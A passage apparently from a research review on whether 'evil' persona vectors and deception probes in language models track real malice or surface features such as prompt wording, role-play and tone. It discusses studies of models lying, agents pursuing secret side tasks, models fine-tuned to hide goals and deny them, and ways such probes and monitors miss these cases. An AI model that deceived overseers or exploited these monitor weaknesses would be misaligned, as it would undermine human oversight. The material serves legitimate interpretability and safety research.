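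The probes may be detecting the instruction to deceive. During training, the model does not deceive anyone. It does not choose its answer, and the answer is the same under both prompts, so the probe can learn only what the model was told to do. One training set contained only the chat's formatting tokens, yet the choice of training set made little difference. The 16 test datasets don't settle the matter, because the researchers created them with differently worded instructions to deceive, and a detector of such instructions should do well on them too.

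One of their examples fits this second reading better. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out or playing down information. When a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answers truthfully, and the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The model was apparently not trying to deceive, but its instructions leaned that way. (A probe built from prompts about outright lying classified the answer correctly, so this was not a failure of every probe.)

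The 70.6% figure also depends on how widely the researchers varied each choice. The prompts covered many kinds of dishonesty, while the facts varied in subject and in logical structure, from simple comparisons to chains of several inferences. Prompts with different meanings should produce different probes, and the analysis does not separate a prompt's meaning from its wording. So the result shows that the prompt matters a great deal, but not all of its influence is necessarily a fault.

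An evil direction has one advantage over these probes: the model writes its own answers, so the direction can reflect their content. But if activations over identical text reveal which instruction the model received, activations over evil answers probably do too. Part of the direction may then represent having been told to be evil. A model that turned malicious without such an instruction would lack that part and could score too low. The score could also be too high for a model that a user had asked to play a villain. Researchers could reduce the problem by feeding the finished answers back to the model without the system prompt and recording the activations, so that any remaining difference would have to come from the answers.

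### Changing the judge and the prompt writer

Two experiments suggest that small choices in the extraction procedure do not completely change the direction. If they did, the direction would be hard to defend as a measure of anything.

When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced their usual judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the evil directions hardly changed, with cosines of 0.994 for descriptions, 0.983 for stories and 0.928 for dialogues. In a separate comparison of all four traits they studied, each trait's two directions had a cosine of at least 0.93. This largely answers the worry that one judge's standard of evil determines the direction, unless both judges apply the same standard. It is only a weak objection to the wording view, because both judges filtered answers to the same prompts, and the much lower cosines appeared when the prompts changed.

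Feng and colleagues varied which model wrote the prompts. They applied the resulting directions to Llama-3-8B and scored them on PersonalityBench, a set of situational questions about the Big Five traits. Prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an average score of 9.60, and prompts by three Qwen2.5 models gave 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93, from the largest model to the smallest. All four scores were above the 8.39 they got by prompting Llama-3-8B with a trait adjective.

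But they did not report cosines between the directions, and directions with similar steering effects can still differ. The three evil directions steered one another's formats even though their cosines were below 0.5, and the same could be true here. The experiment also covered only ordinary personality traits. Prompt writers may differ more over evil, since one writer may imagine a gloating sadist and another a corrupt official.

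### What the control directions rule out

Another defence is that arbitrary directions do not make a model evil. Pushing hard on a model's activations can disrupt its output, and a judge might mistake some of the disruption for malice. To check this, researchers steer with a random direction of the same length as the real one, at the same layer. As a second control, they take the answers that produced the real direction, keep or flip each answer's label with equal probability, and subtract the averages as usual. If the resulting direction also made the model evil, the original labels would be irrelevant.

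Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both controls on OLMo for four traits at five checkpoints, with three random versions of each control. The controls had almost no effect, and the real directions' effects were 3 to 10 times larger. For evil, neither control raised the score. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases, while the real direction raised it. The effect of the evil direction therefore depends on a systematic difference between the two sets of answers.

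The controls cannot distinguish a direction that captures only malice from one that also captures role-play and hostile tone, because shuffling the labels removes the connection with all three. In the earlier invented example, the evil answers average (2, 3, 2) for malice, role-play and hostile tone, and the good answers average (0, 0, 0). After shuffling, both groups average about (1, 1.5, 1), so the difference between them is close to zero. The flawed direction (2, 3, 2) would outperform this control just as easily as the pure malice direction (2, 0, 0).

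These controls also test only steering. Noël shuffled labels to test directions used for reading activations, and the results were much worse. For evaluation awareness, the shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores an earlier study had published for real ones. The test texts differed so much on the surface that a classifier using only word counts separated them almost perfectly (0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Almost any direction might separate such texts to some extent, especially since the published method reports the best layer's result. An evil direction that separates villains' speeches from helpful advice could succeed because of the same weakness in the test.

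### Separating the trait from its prompts

Varying the suspected surface feature is a more informative check. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this with probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe had learned to distinguish exam-style questions from casual requests. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in an exam format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It labelled none of the test items written in a casual style as tests.

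Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted purpose. The error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified all the casual test items. This is encouraging, but the test items came from the same four collections as the training items, so the probe may have learned to distinguish the collections rather than the purpose.

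The equivalent test for evil would use malicious and kind characters who each speak in both a theatrical and a plain style. Subtracting the kind characters' activations from the malicious characters' within each style, then averaging the results, would cancel the theatrical manner. If the resulting direction were close to the standard one, theatrical wording could not be a large part of the standard direction.

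The base-model prompts of Moskvoretskii and colleagues control for some differences in framing. Both sides describe a man named Alex, so the model has a character to portray in either case. A base model also has no training in how to act as an assistant or when to refuse. Yet the evil direction from the final pretraining checkpoint had more than half as much effect on the finished assistant as the assistant's own direction did. Role-play, refusal and obedience to an odd instruction are unlikely to explain that effect. Tone still could, because the sample prompts describe the evil Alex in menacing language and the good Alex in warm language. In the dialogue examples, too, his evil advice is cold and his harmless advice is considerate, so what the formats share may include a difference in tone.

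## The view that the direction is a useful tool with no single meaning

An "evil" direction may not stand for anything, although everyone in the dispute so far takes it to stand for a shared concept, a stock villain or the wording of a prompt. Adding a vector could make a model's text more evil even if the model does not use that vector to represent evil, just as aspirin brings down a fever even though the amount of aspirin in the blood does not measure the fever. And if many other vectors would work equally well, the question of whose concept this one captures may have no answer.

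### Why behaviour cannot single out one direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this suspicion into a proof. They start from the activation h that a model computes for a prompt at the steered layer. The later layers convert h into logits, which are scores for every token that could come next. A small push αv changes the logits by approximately

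αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that activation changes.

Now suppose that some non-zero vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. Adding it to the steering vector gives

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

To this approximation, steering with v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as steering with v, so infinitely many directions fit the behaviour equally well. J differs from prompt to prompt, but testing more prompts helps rule out these alternatives only if adding v₀ changes the output for at least one prompt.

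For example, if only the first two of a model's three activations affect its output, the vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) steer it identically, though their cosine similarity is only 0.38.

The proof depends on v₀ existing, which isn't guaranteed. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so J has many more rows than columns, and every direction could in principle affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions in a large model have little effect on the output, but v₀ must have none. The approximation also holds only for small pushes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the effect of steering rises with strength, peaks and then falls, whereas αJv grows in proportion to α.

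The proof is about what steering experiments can establish, so even a flawless one would leave open whether the model has a direction for evil. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers add up to ten, we can't tell what either number is, but each still has a value.

### Five traits and two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built difference-of-means directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not for evil, using 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. They then used ready-made classifiers to score the steered text.

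The main test compared text steered by v alone with text steered by v plus a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to v. The measure was Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and anything below 0.2 counted as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait and 100 test prompts, the average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Sampling noise alone could produce an average of around 0.11 with that many prompts, so the added vectors made hardly any detectable difference.

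But a vector of length 1 may be tiny compared with v, whose length the paper does not give. Adding the random vector turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, but by only about 6 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.995) if v has length 10, in which case the test compares v with nearly the same vector. For other models, *Playing Devil's Advocate* had to multiply vectors of length 1 by 200 or 2,000 to reduce sycophancy. Activations vary greatly in scale from model to model, so those figures don't show whether a length of 1 is small for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

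An appendix to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* has a fairer comparison, in which the added perpendicular vector is as long as v. Each entry in the table is the change in the logits from adding this vector, divided by the change from v itself. If the added vector had no effect on the logits, every entry would be 0.

| Trait | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
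| Formality | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Truthfulness | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| Politeness | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Agreeableness | 0.85 | 0.71 |

In Qwen, adding a random perpendicular vector changes the output about as much as adding the steering vector v does. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude from the same data that perpendicular additions are less disruptive. They divide the change from adding the perpendicular vector by the change from replacing v with a random vector of equal length, and get ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v removes one vector as well as adding another. Two equal changes at right angles combine into one √2 times as long, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if no direction were special. Qwen's ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower because v moves its logits more than a random vector of the same length does, which suggests that v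 is not interchangeable with other directions in Llama.

Their best reply is that a random vector changes the output without favouring the trait. This is plausible, and it would explain why the classifiers detected so little difference. But if they accept it, they can no longer claim that the outputs are the same. Someone who thinks v is the model's one true direction for formality would also predict the remaining result, since v plus a random vector still contains v and would still make the text formal.

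Other results in the paper are less clear-cut. With 50 added vectors per trait, the average d rose above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In another experiment with different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to build the directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variation in the classifiers' scores for those traits. But calculating d already involves dividing by that variation, so greater variation should make d smaller.

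### Directions that disagree and act alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27 for every trait. The cosine of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. They describe these two vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions (the angle is about 123 degrees).

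If one vector makes text more positive, a vector that points partly the other way should normally make it more negative. Their scores could match because the two vectors produce the same sentiment in different ways, or because neither had much effect. The paper compares the two steered outputs with each other, but for the principal component it reports no comparison with unsteered text. Software usually returns a principal component with length 1, which may again be too short to have much effect. Its sign is also arbitrary, so the −0.54 could as easily have been +0.54.

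*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that the principal component steered these traits. Frising and Balcells looked for directions for the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The directions of greatest variance tended to be similar whichever trait they were computed for, and Frising and Balcells concluded that these directions held no information about the traits.

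*Playing Devil's Advocate* provides better evidence that different directions can change the same behavior, because it measures every effect against the unsteered model. It compares a vector built to control sycophancy with vectors for three roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) built without sycophancy in mind. The role vectors were almost perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17, but still had 68% of its average effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

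The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result. Random vectors of the same length hardly affected Gemma's sycophancy, and each role's effect was 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and the roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average.

This supports the view that a vector's effect does not determine its meaning. Someone who saw only the drop in flattery could have labelled the Skeptic vector "honesty". An "evil" vector could work by making the model play an actor or lose its inhibitions, and a judge that scored only the text would still label it "evil".

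Perpendicular vectors can share a component, though. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are perpendicular, but each contains one unit of the first activation, and that unit could be responsible for all of their effects. This explanation works only for a limited number of vectors. The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular ones cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 11 of them could each have a cosine of 0.3 with a single "true" direction. Finding hundreds of equally effective perpendicular vectors of ordinary length would therefore rule out a shared component, but finding two or three would not. The evil directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues built from different formats raised evil scores in one another's formats, but they had cosines well above zero, so they are even easier to explain by a shared component.

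*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of texts used to build a vector differed in similar ways, and when the vector separated the two sets of texts well. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if every direction were an arbitrary tool. The pattern suggests that a single direction approximates some behaviours well and others poorly.

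### The argument and monitoring

The proof applies to steering but not to projection. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) steer the three-activation model identically, but projecting onto them produces very different scores. Suppose an evil text has the activation (3, 4, 0) and a harmless one has (0, 0, 6). Their scores are 5 and 0 with the first vector, but about 1.9 and 5.5 with the second, so a monitor that used the second would flag the harmless text instead of the evil one.

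Scoring a varied set of labelled texts can distinguish the two vectors even though steering cannot, so it can help show what a direction measures. The example is one more reason not to trust a direction as a detector of evil merely because steering with it makes a model more evil.

An appendix to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* tries to measure how much of the activation space has no effect on the output. It collects activations for 200 prompts and counts the directions along which they vary noticeably, finding between 57 and 63 in Llama, which has 4,096 activations per token. But 200 prompts cannot reveal more than 200 such directions, so at least 95% of the space would have counted as empty in any case. (The printed percentages don't follow from these counts either. They put the empty share of Llama's space at about 94%, whereas 57 out of 4,096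 would leave 98.6%.)

The larger problem is that this method finds directions in which activations hardly vary, while the proof needs directions that later layers ignore. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown these to be the same. The difference matters for monitoring. Adding a direction in which activations hardly vary would raise or lower every score by about the same amount, so it would not change the ranking of texts. But it could change the ranking later if the monitor scored an unusual text whose activations did vary in that direction.

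### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

If a direction were simply the model's concept of a trait, we might expect the same one to be best at detecting the trait and at producing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They constructed a continuous range of directions,

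w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how much activations vary among texts of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, w is practically the difference of means. When λ is small, w gives less weight to anything that varies a lot within a class.

An invented example shows why that adjustment helps with detection. Suppose evil texts average 2 units higher than good texts in both malice and hostile tone, but within each class the variance is 1 for malice and 9 for tone. The difference of means is (2, 2), and along that direction the averages for evil and good texts are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Dividing each component by the variance of its feature gives (2, 0.22), along which the averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. The adjusted direction is the better detector because it gives little weight to the noisier feature.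 To produce text like the evil examples, though, we would want to raise both malice and hostile tone, as the difference of means does.

That is roughly what Sadeghi and Becker found. They compared steering effects after setting each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Across ten depths in each model, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected best in 59 of 60 cases. The best detectors ranked a text with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, though, the best detectors steered about as well as the difference of means.

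Persona vectors are differences of means, which suit steering, so people who use them for monitoring may be using the weaker detector. Sadeghi and Becker did not study evil, and they read activations at a text's last token instead of averaging over an answer, so the gap between the two detectors could be a different size for persona vectors. The better detector could also be picking up a surface feature of the labelled texts, so it isn't necessarily a better measure of the concept.

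Other studies have found the same gap. Frising and Balcells used regression to find directions that predicted the Big Five scores of 406 fictional characters. These directions cleanly separated adjectives that fit a trait from adjectives that don't. Steering with them changed which statements the model chose from a list but had limited influence on what it wrote freely. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that a linear method could easily read a model's decision to use a tool, but the direction that best controlled the decision was nearly perpendicular to the activations it acted on.

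*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) gives a clear example. Two probes on the same layer of a Qwen model, one for eagerness to use tools and one for risk tolerance, predicted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.792 and 0.795). Steering with the tool-use vector made the model use more tools, but steering with the risk vector only suppressed what the model was already doing.

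### What steering can show

Steering still has some value as evidence, but how much depends on the comparisons that go with it. Wu and colleagues accept that a direction is specific to a concept only if three conditions are met. For example, a direction for Paris must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. In five Qwen3 models, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the tool view, which holds that the choice of direction hardly matters. Evil is an abstract concept, however, and directions for abstract concepts had weaker effects than those for objects, people and cities.

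Without such comparisons, a label can be misleading. Yap built vectors for five traits of AI agents, including autonomy, persistence and deference, and found that all five mainly changed whether the model acted by itself or asked the user for help. At its most effective setting, the "deference" vector made the model ask for help less and act independently more. This is less surprising given that the prompts used to build the vector defined deference partly as following instructions literally. A researcher who had tested only that vector might have concluded that it measured initiative.

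Random directions can also have large effects. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built directions for four states, such as happy versus sad, and steered models while asking them to rate that state from 0 to 9. The ratings moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But when they tried 20 random directions of the same length in the two smaller Llama models, only four of the eight effects from the original directions were larger than all the random ones.

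### Fifty-three traits as a diagnosis

Zeng and colleagues accept that a direction need not be the model's concept of a trait and look for another use for it. They suggest treating persona vectors as a diagnostic instrument that shows which behaviours training has made habitual, left dormant or blocked. They built directions for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, added each one at up to 2.5 times its original length, and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

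- Natural traits score at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- Steerable traits start below 70 and gain at least 10.
- Intractable traits start below 70 and gain less, or the model won't write usable examples of them (as happened with evil in gpt-oss-20b).

All nine task-related traits, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The traits that gained most from steering were mostly exaggerated or undesirable ones, such as hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination in Qwen. On 16 of 17 traits of a therapist's manner, the models' defaults matched a psychologist's view of what is desirable. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's defaults follow the norms it was trained on, and that steering mainly brings out departures from those norms.

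Some of this pattern comes from the scale, because a trait that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points, however good its direction is. Subtracting the vector would be a better test, since that should make the model less resourceful if the direction controls resourcefulness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this systematically. They also ran no controls with random vectors of equal length or shuffled labels, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait direction.

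The directions also contribute less to the diagnosis than one might expect. Zeng and colleagues devised a quick test that uses no steering. It scores the model's ordinary answers and checks whether the model will write examples of the trait. This test gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss, so most of what they learned about the models' habits could have come from reading the models' answers. The directions add information about how easily someone can bring out a behaviour that the model doesn't normally show, which is useful whatever the evil direction means. In Qwen, for example, none of the 19 traits in the group that includes evil was intractable.

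### What a user may claim

On the tool view, a user can say that adding a vector at a given layer and strength raised a judge's evil score by a certain amount, compared with no steering and with random vectors of the same length. If they have tested it separately, they can also say that projections onto the vector separated certain malicious texts from certain harmless ones. They cannot use either result to support the other, or describe the vector as the location of the model's concept of evil. Zeng and colleagues similarly say that successful steering does not make a vector "the unique or complete semantic representation of the trait".

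Many users could accept these limits. A company that wants a ruder chatbot for a comedy app needs a vector that reliably makes it ruder, and can check this by reading the chatbot's replies.

Monitoring for evil is harder to treat this way, because its main purpose is to catch cases nobody has tested, possibly in a model that behaves well whenever people are checking. We can expect a score to be reliable in those cases only if we have some reason to think it tracks malice rather than something that happened to accompany malice in the test texts, and the tool view gives no such reason. The question of whose evil went into the vector also remains, since a difference of means always comes from particular texts, and those texts reflect someone's idea of evil even if the model has no single direction for it.

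## Whether the direction separates evil from things that resemble it

Almost any of the directions described so far would score a sadist's rant above a nurse's advice. Less clear-cut texts are more informative, because the four views disagree about how those texts should score. An actor's threats, a sarcastic joke and a rude but well-meant warning all share features with malicious writing, while a courteous swindler's letter may share hardly any.

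### What each view predicts

| Text | Shared concept | Villain stereotype | Wording of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain's speech, recited by an actor | Low | High | High, because the speaker is playing a part |
| Sarcastic joke | Low | Slightly raised | Raised, because it departs from an assistant's usual manner |
| Rude warning from someone who wants to help | Low | Fairly high | Depends on how rude the evil answers were |
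| Courteous message from someone who means harm | High | Low | Low, unless a prompt asked for it |
| Calm memo from an official arranging deportations | High or low, depending on whose concept it is | Low | Low |

The tool view has no column because it concerns steering and makes no prediction about scores.

The shared-concept column assumes that the direction measures the speaker's malice, but a model could instead use it to represent evil as a subject. People who read a historian's account of a massacre think about evil without suspecting the historian, and a villain's monologue is about evil whoever performs it. A high score for the monologue would therefore show that a monitor can't use the score to tell whether the speaker means harm, but it would not prove that the model lacks a sound concept of evil. The historian's account would help to show whether the direction responds to the subject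 or to the villain's manner, since it has only the subject.

Most of the direct tests that use look-alikes concern deception rather than evil. They are still the best place to start, because harmless statements can also resemble lies.

### Recited lies and open jokes

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that an earlier team had trained to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on statements of fact that the model began after being told to be honest or to deceive. The other was trained on scenes in which the model played a character with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues ran both probes on answers that resemble lies but aren't meant to fool anyone. The table shows how many of these answers each probe classified as deceptive.

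| Honest text | Probe from factual statements | Probe from role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, recited lies | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Beliefs of a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| An alien's view of Earth, paraphrased lies, translated lies | Under 36% | Under 36% |

In the recital test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and repeats a line from the prompt, such as a student's invented excuse that his grandmother has just had surgery. Both probes failed this test, which is like having an actor recite a villain's lines, except that the character is a liar.

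Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, to false information or to deception as a topic, and not to an intention to deceive. Translating a lie into Spanish set off the probes far less often than reciting one in character. Both tasks involve false text about deception, so the difference could be due to role-play. It could also be due to the scoring, which averages over the whole answer. In the samples Gupta and colleagues print, the translator and the paraphraser surround the lie with honest remarks about the job they have done, while the actor's line stands alone. Those remarks would dilute the lie's effect on the average.

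The alien's low rate may also have little to do with role-play. In the printed sample, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country on Earth, while the peasant says that the human eye can see evil spirits. If most of the alien's answers were true, they were a weak test.

A false-positive rate depends on where the researchers set the threshold. If all unusual text raises the scores but real lies raise them more, a stricter threshold might separate lies from jokes. We can't tell, because Gupta and colleagues give only the false-positive rates for these tests. They also ran the factual-statement probe on complete answers, although it was trained on unfinished ones. They present the result as evidence about these two probes and not about probes in general, which seems right. However, they cite earlier evidence of this weakness from Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed in 2024 that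 probes could fail on something as simple as negation.

### How far this carries over to evil

Deception and evil both depend on the speaker's state of mind. A lie requires a speaker who believes otherwise, and malice requires a wish to do harm, so the same sentence can be sincere, acted or a joke. Researchers also build detectors for both from opposed instructions, so an evil direction could fail for the same reasons as the deception probes.

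The evil direction may well do worse than the deception probes. A good lie reads like a true statement, so a deception probe can't rely on tone alone. In the standard recipe, the evil answers almost always differ in tone from the kind ones, so the evil direction could rely on it. The recipe also resembles the role-play probe more closely than the other deception probe, since every evil answer comes from a model instructed to be an evil assistant. The role-play probe had the higher false-positive rate in all the tests.

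Good results for deception are harder to carry over to malice. When a model has the right answer but writes a wrong one, a probe may be able to detect the conflict in the activations. Malice need not involve such a conflict. A sadist who says he enjoys other people's pain is telling the truth, so a method that relies on a mismatch between belief and statement would not detect his malice, although it might help with a sadist who denies it.

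### Whether the labels are right

Calling the recital result a mistake assumes that the probes' own training examples were real deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to get something. A poker player who bluffs does this by predicting what the opponent will think, whereas an opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex.

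Role-play makes the labels particularly doubtful. In one scenario from a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with fiction in which the agent conceals his nerves and promises that the documents are safe. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably treating the prompt as a writing exercise and so wasn't trying to deceive anyone. When they asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer.

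Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity, and they think its belief about itself had changed. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may not be lying.

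These doubts are, if anything, more damaging for evil. The positive examples in the contrast set are mostly villains' speeches that a model produced on request and that could hurt nobody. If an actor's monologue is harmless, so are the texts that define the direction. A high score for the monologue would then be correct by those labels, which separate villainous performances from kind ones. The evil prompts tell the model that it is an evil assistant rather than asking it to pretend, so some of the answers might reflect a temporary change of character, as with Gemini and Qwen. But Smith and colleagues found no such change when they asked for implausible or fictional characters, and an openly evil assistant is fairly implausible.

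To get a direction that separates malice from performance, researchers would need examples of malice that isn't performed. Models that became malicious after training on bad advice are one possible source, since nobody told them to be villains. Smith and colleagues suggest checking such cases by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining works. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit rather than a plan to mislead. Baumeister's distinction between robbers and sadists suggests a similar check for malice. If a model keeps hurting someone when doing so no longer benefits it, gain can't be the motive. The behaviour could still be a reflex, so one check of this kind wouldn't be enough to establish malice.

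### Deception on orders and deception under temptation

A model that deceives people in ordinary use usually does so without instructions. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. In both cases, the system prompt described a situation and stated a relevant fact, and a user asked about that fact. In the instructed case, the prompt also told the model to be honest, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous case, the prompt gave the model only an incentive to mislead, and a judge model decided whether the answer was deceptive.

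When Luikham computed the directions for the two cases from the answers, their cosines were 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. These figures are close to the cosines between evil directions from different formats, and they similarly support the conclusion that the directions share a large component but are not the same. The cosines rose when Luikham removed the direction that distinguished one setting from the other.

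Probes transferred better from spontaneous deception to instructed deception than the other way round.

| Probe learned from | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 100% |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 93.4% |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 89.3% at best |

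The asymmetry is smaller than it looks, because spontaneous deception was harder for every probe to detect and the instructed probe still achieved 96% of the accuracy of one built to detect it. The instructed probe was much worse at classifying the type of deception. Luikham reports that instructed probes correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but over 99% of honest answers. They seem to have been heavily biased toward classifying answers as honest.

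The instructed directions mostly had stronger steering effects. On the spontaneous prompts, the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous one raised it only to 46. For omission on the same prompts, however, the spontaneous direction was stronger. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the model's activations, so a direction computed from it has stronger effects.

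The persona-vector recipe uses only instructed behaviour. If evil works like deception here, the resulting direction is better at producing evil text than at recognising uninstructed evil. Luikham studied a single model, used scenarios written by another model, and had few examples of spontaneous fabrication, so the size of the gap could easily differ in other settings. The spontaneous cases are also not entirely natural, since the prompts still encouraged misleading answers.

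### Probes that catch real lies

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that detectors can pick up more than appearances. It avoids the dispute over intention by looking only for statements that the model itself believes to be false. The construction of its dataset of 163,016 conversations addresses several of the problems above.

About three quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant's earlier answer was accurate. The earlier answer and the final reply can each be honest or deceptive, in any combination. For example, the assistant may admit to an earlier lie or falsely claim that an honest answer was a lie. Earlier deception therefore doesn't show whether the final reply is a lie, so a probe that responded only to suspicious-looking conversations would do badly.

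Hollinsworth and colleagues usually use the probes to score two possible replies to the same question, "Yes" and "No", and subtract one score from the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that the question is whether the assistant has been truthful, a false reply adds 2 to a probe's score, and a villainous tone earlier in the conversation adds 3. The tone adds 3 to the scores of both replies, so subtraction cancels it and leaves only the difference of 2 due to the false reply.

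| Conversation so far | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villainous tone, assistant lied | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Villainous tone, assistant was honest | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Plain tone, assistant lied | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain tone, assistant was honest | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The scores for "Yes" alone would rank an honest villain above a plain-spoken liar. The differences between the two replies' scores depend only on whether the assistant lied, because the tone adds the same amount to both. Real scores won't be exactly additive, but taking differences should help wherever the look-alike feature belongs to the conversation rather than to the reply.

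Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else. Their best probe ranked a step toward the secret task above an innocent step 98.7% of the time in one set of scenarios, SHADE-Arena, and 98.0% in another, BashArena. The best language models that read the agents' actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%, but cost far more to run. Some of the innocent steps came from agents that had received the secret instructions but hadn't yet acted on them. A probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged those steps too, so the results partly address the suspicion that such probes respond to what the model was told to do.

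They also fine-tuned models to have a hidden goal and deny it, or used models that others had trained this way. True and false denials read the same, so nobody could sort them by tone. On five of eight such models, the probes ranked false denials above true ones between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time. On the other three, the rates were 83%, 81% and 63%. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied did about as well on average, so much of this information was available without reading activations.

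One of the eight models promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to users on a free plan. The probe detected the model's denials of this goal to business customers almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. They conclude that a probe may find nothing if a model's malicious persona isn't active during the check.

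These results don't contradict those of Gupta and colleagues, because the main tests compared lies with sincere statements, not with jokes or rehearsals. The new probes might still fail on a recited line. But the results show that the earlier failures needn't be permanent. More varied data, better-matched examples and comparing two replies to the same question made it possible to distinguish texts that look identical.

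A similar method for evil would ask the model whether it meant to hurt the user and compare the scores for "Yes" and "No". This would detect lies about malice rather than malice itself. That may be enough for some purposes, since open malice is already visible in the text and the worrying kind is concealed. It would not catch Baumeister's idealists, who think they are doing good and so have nothing to lie about. Probes can miss such models almost completely, as Haralambiev found in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) with a model trained to see its hostility as protective.

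### Cruelty, coldness and other neighbours

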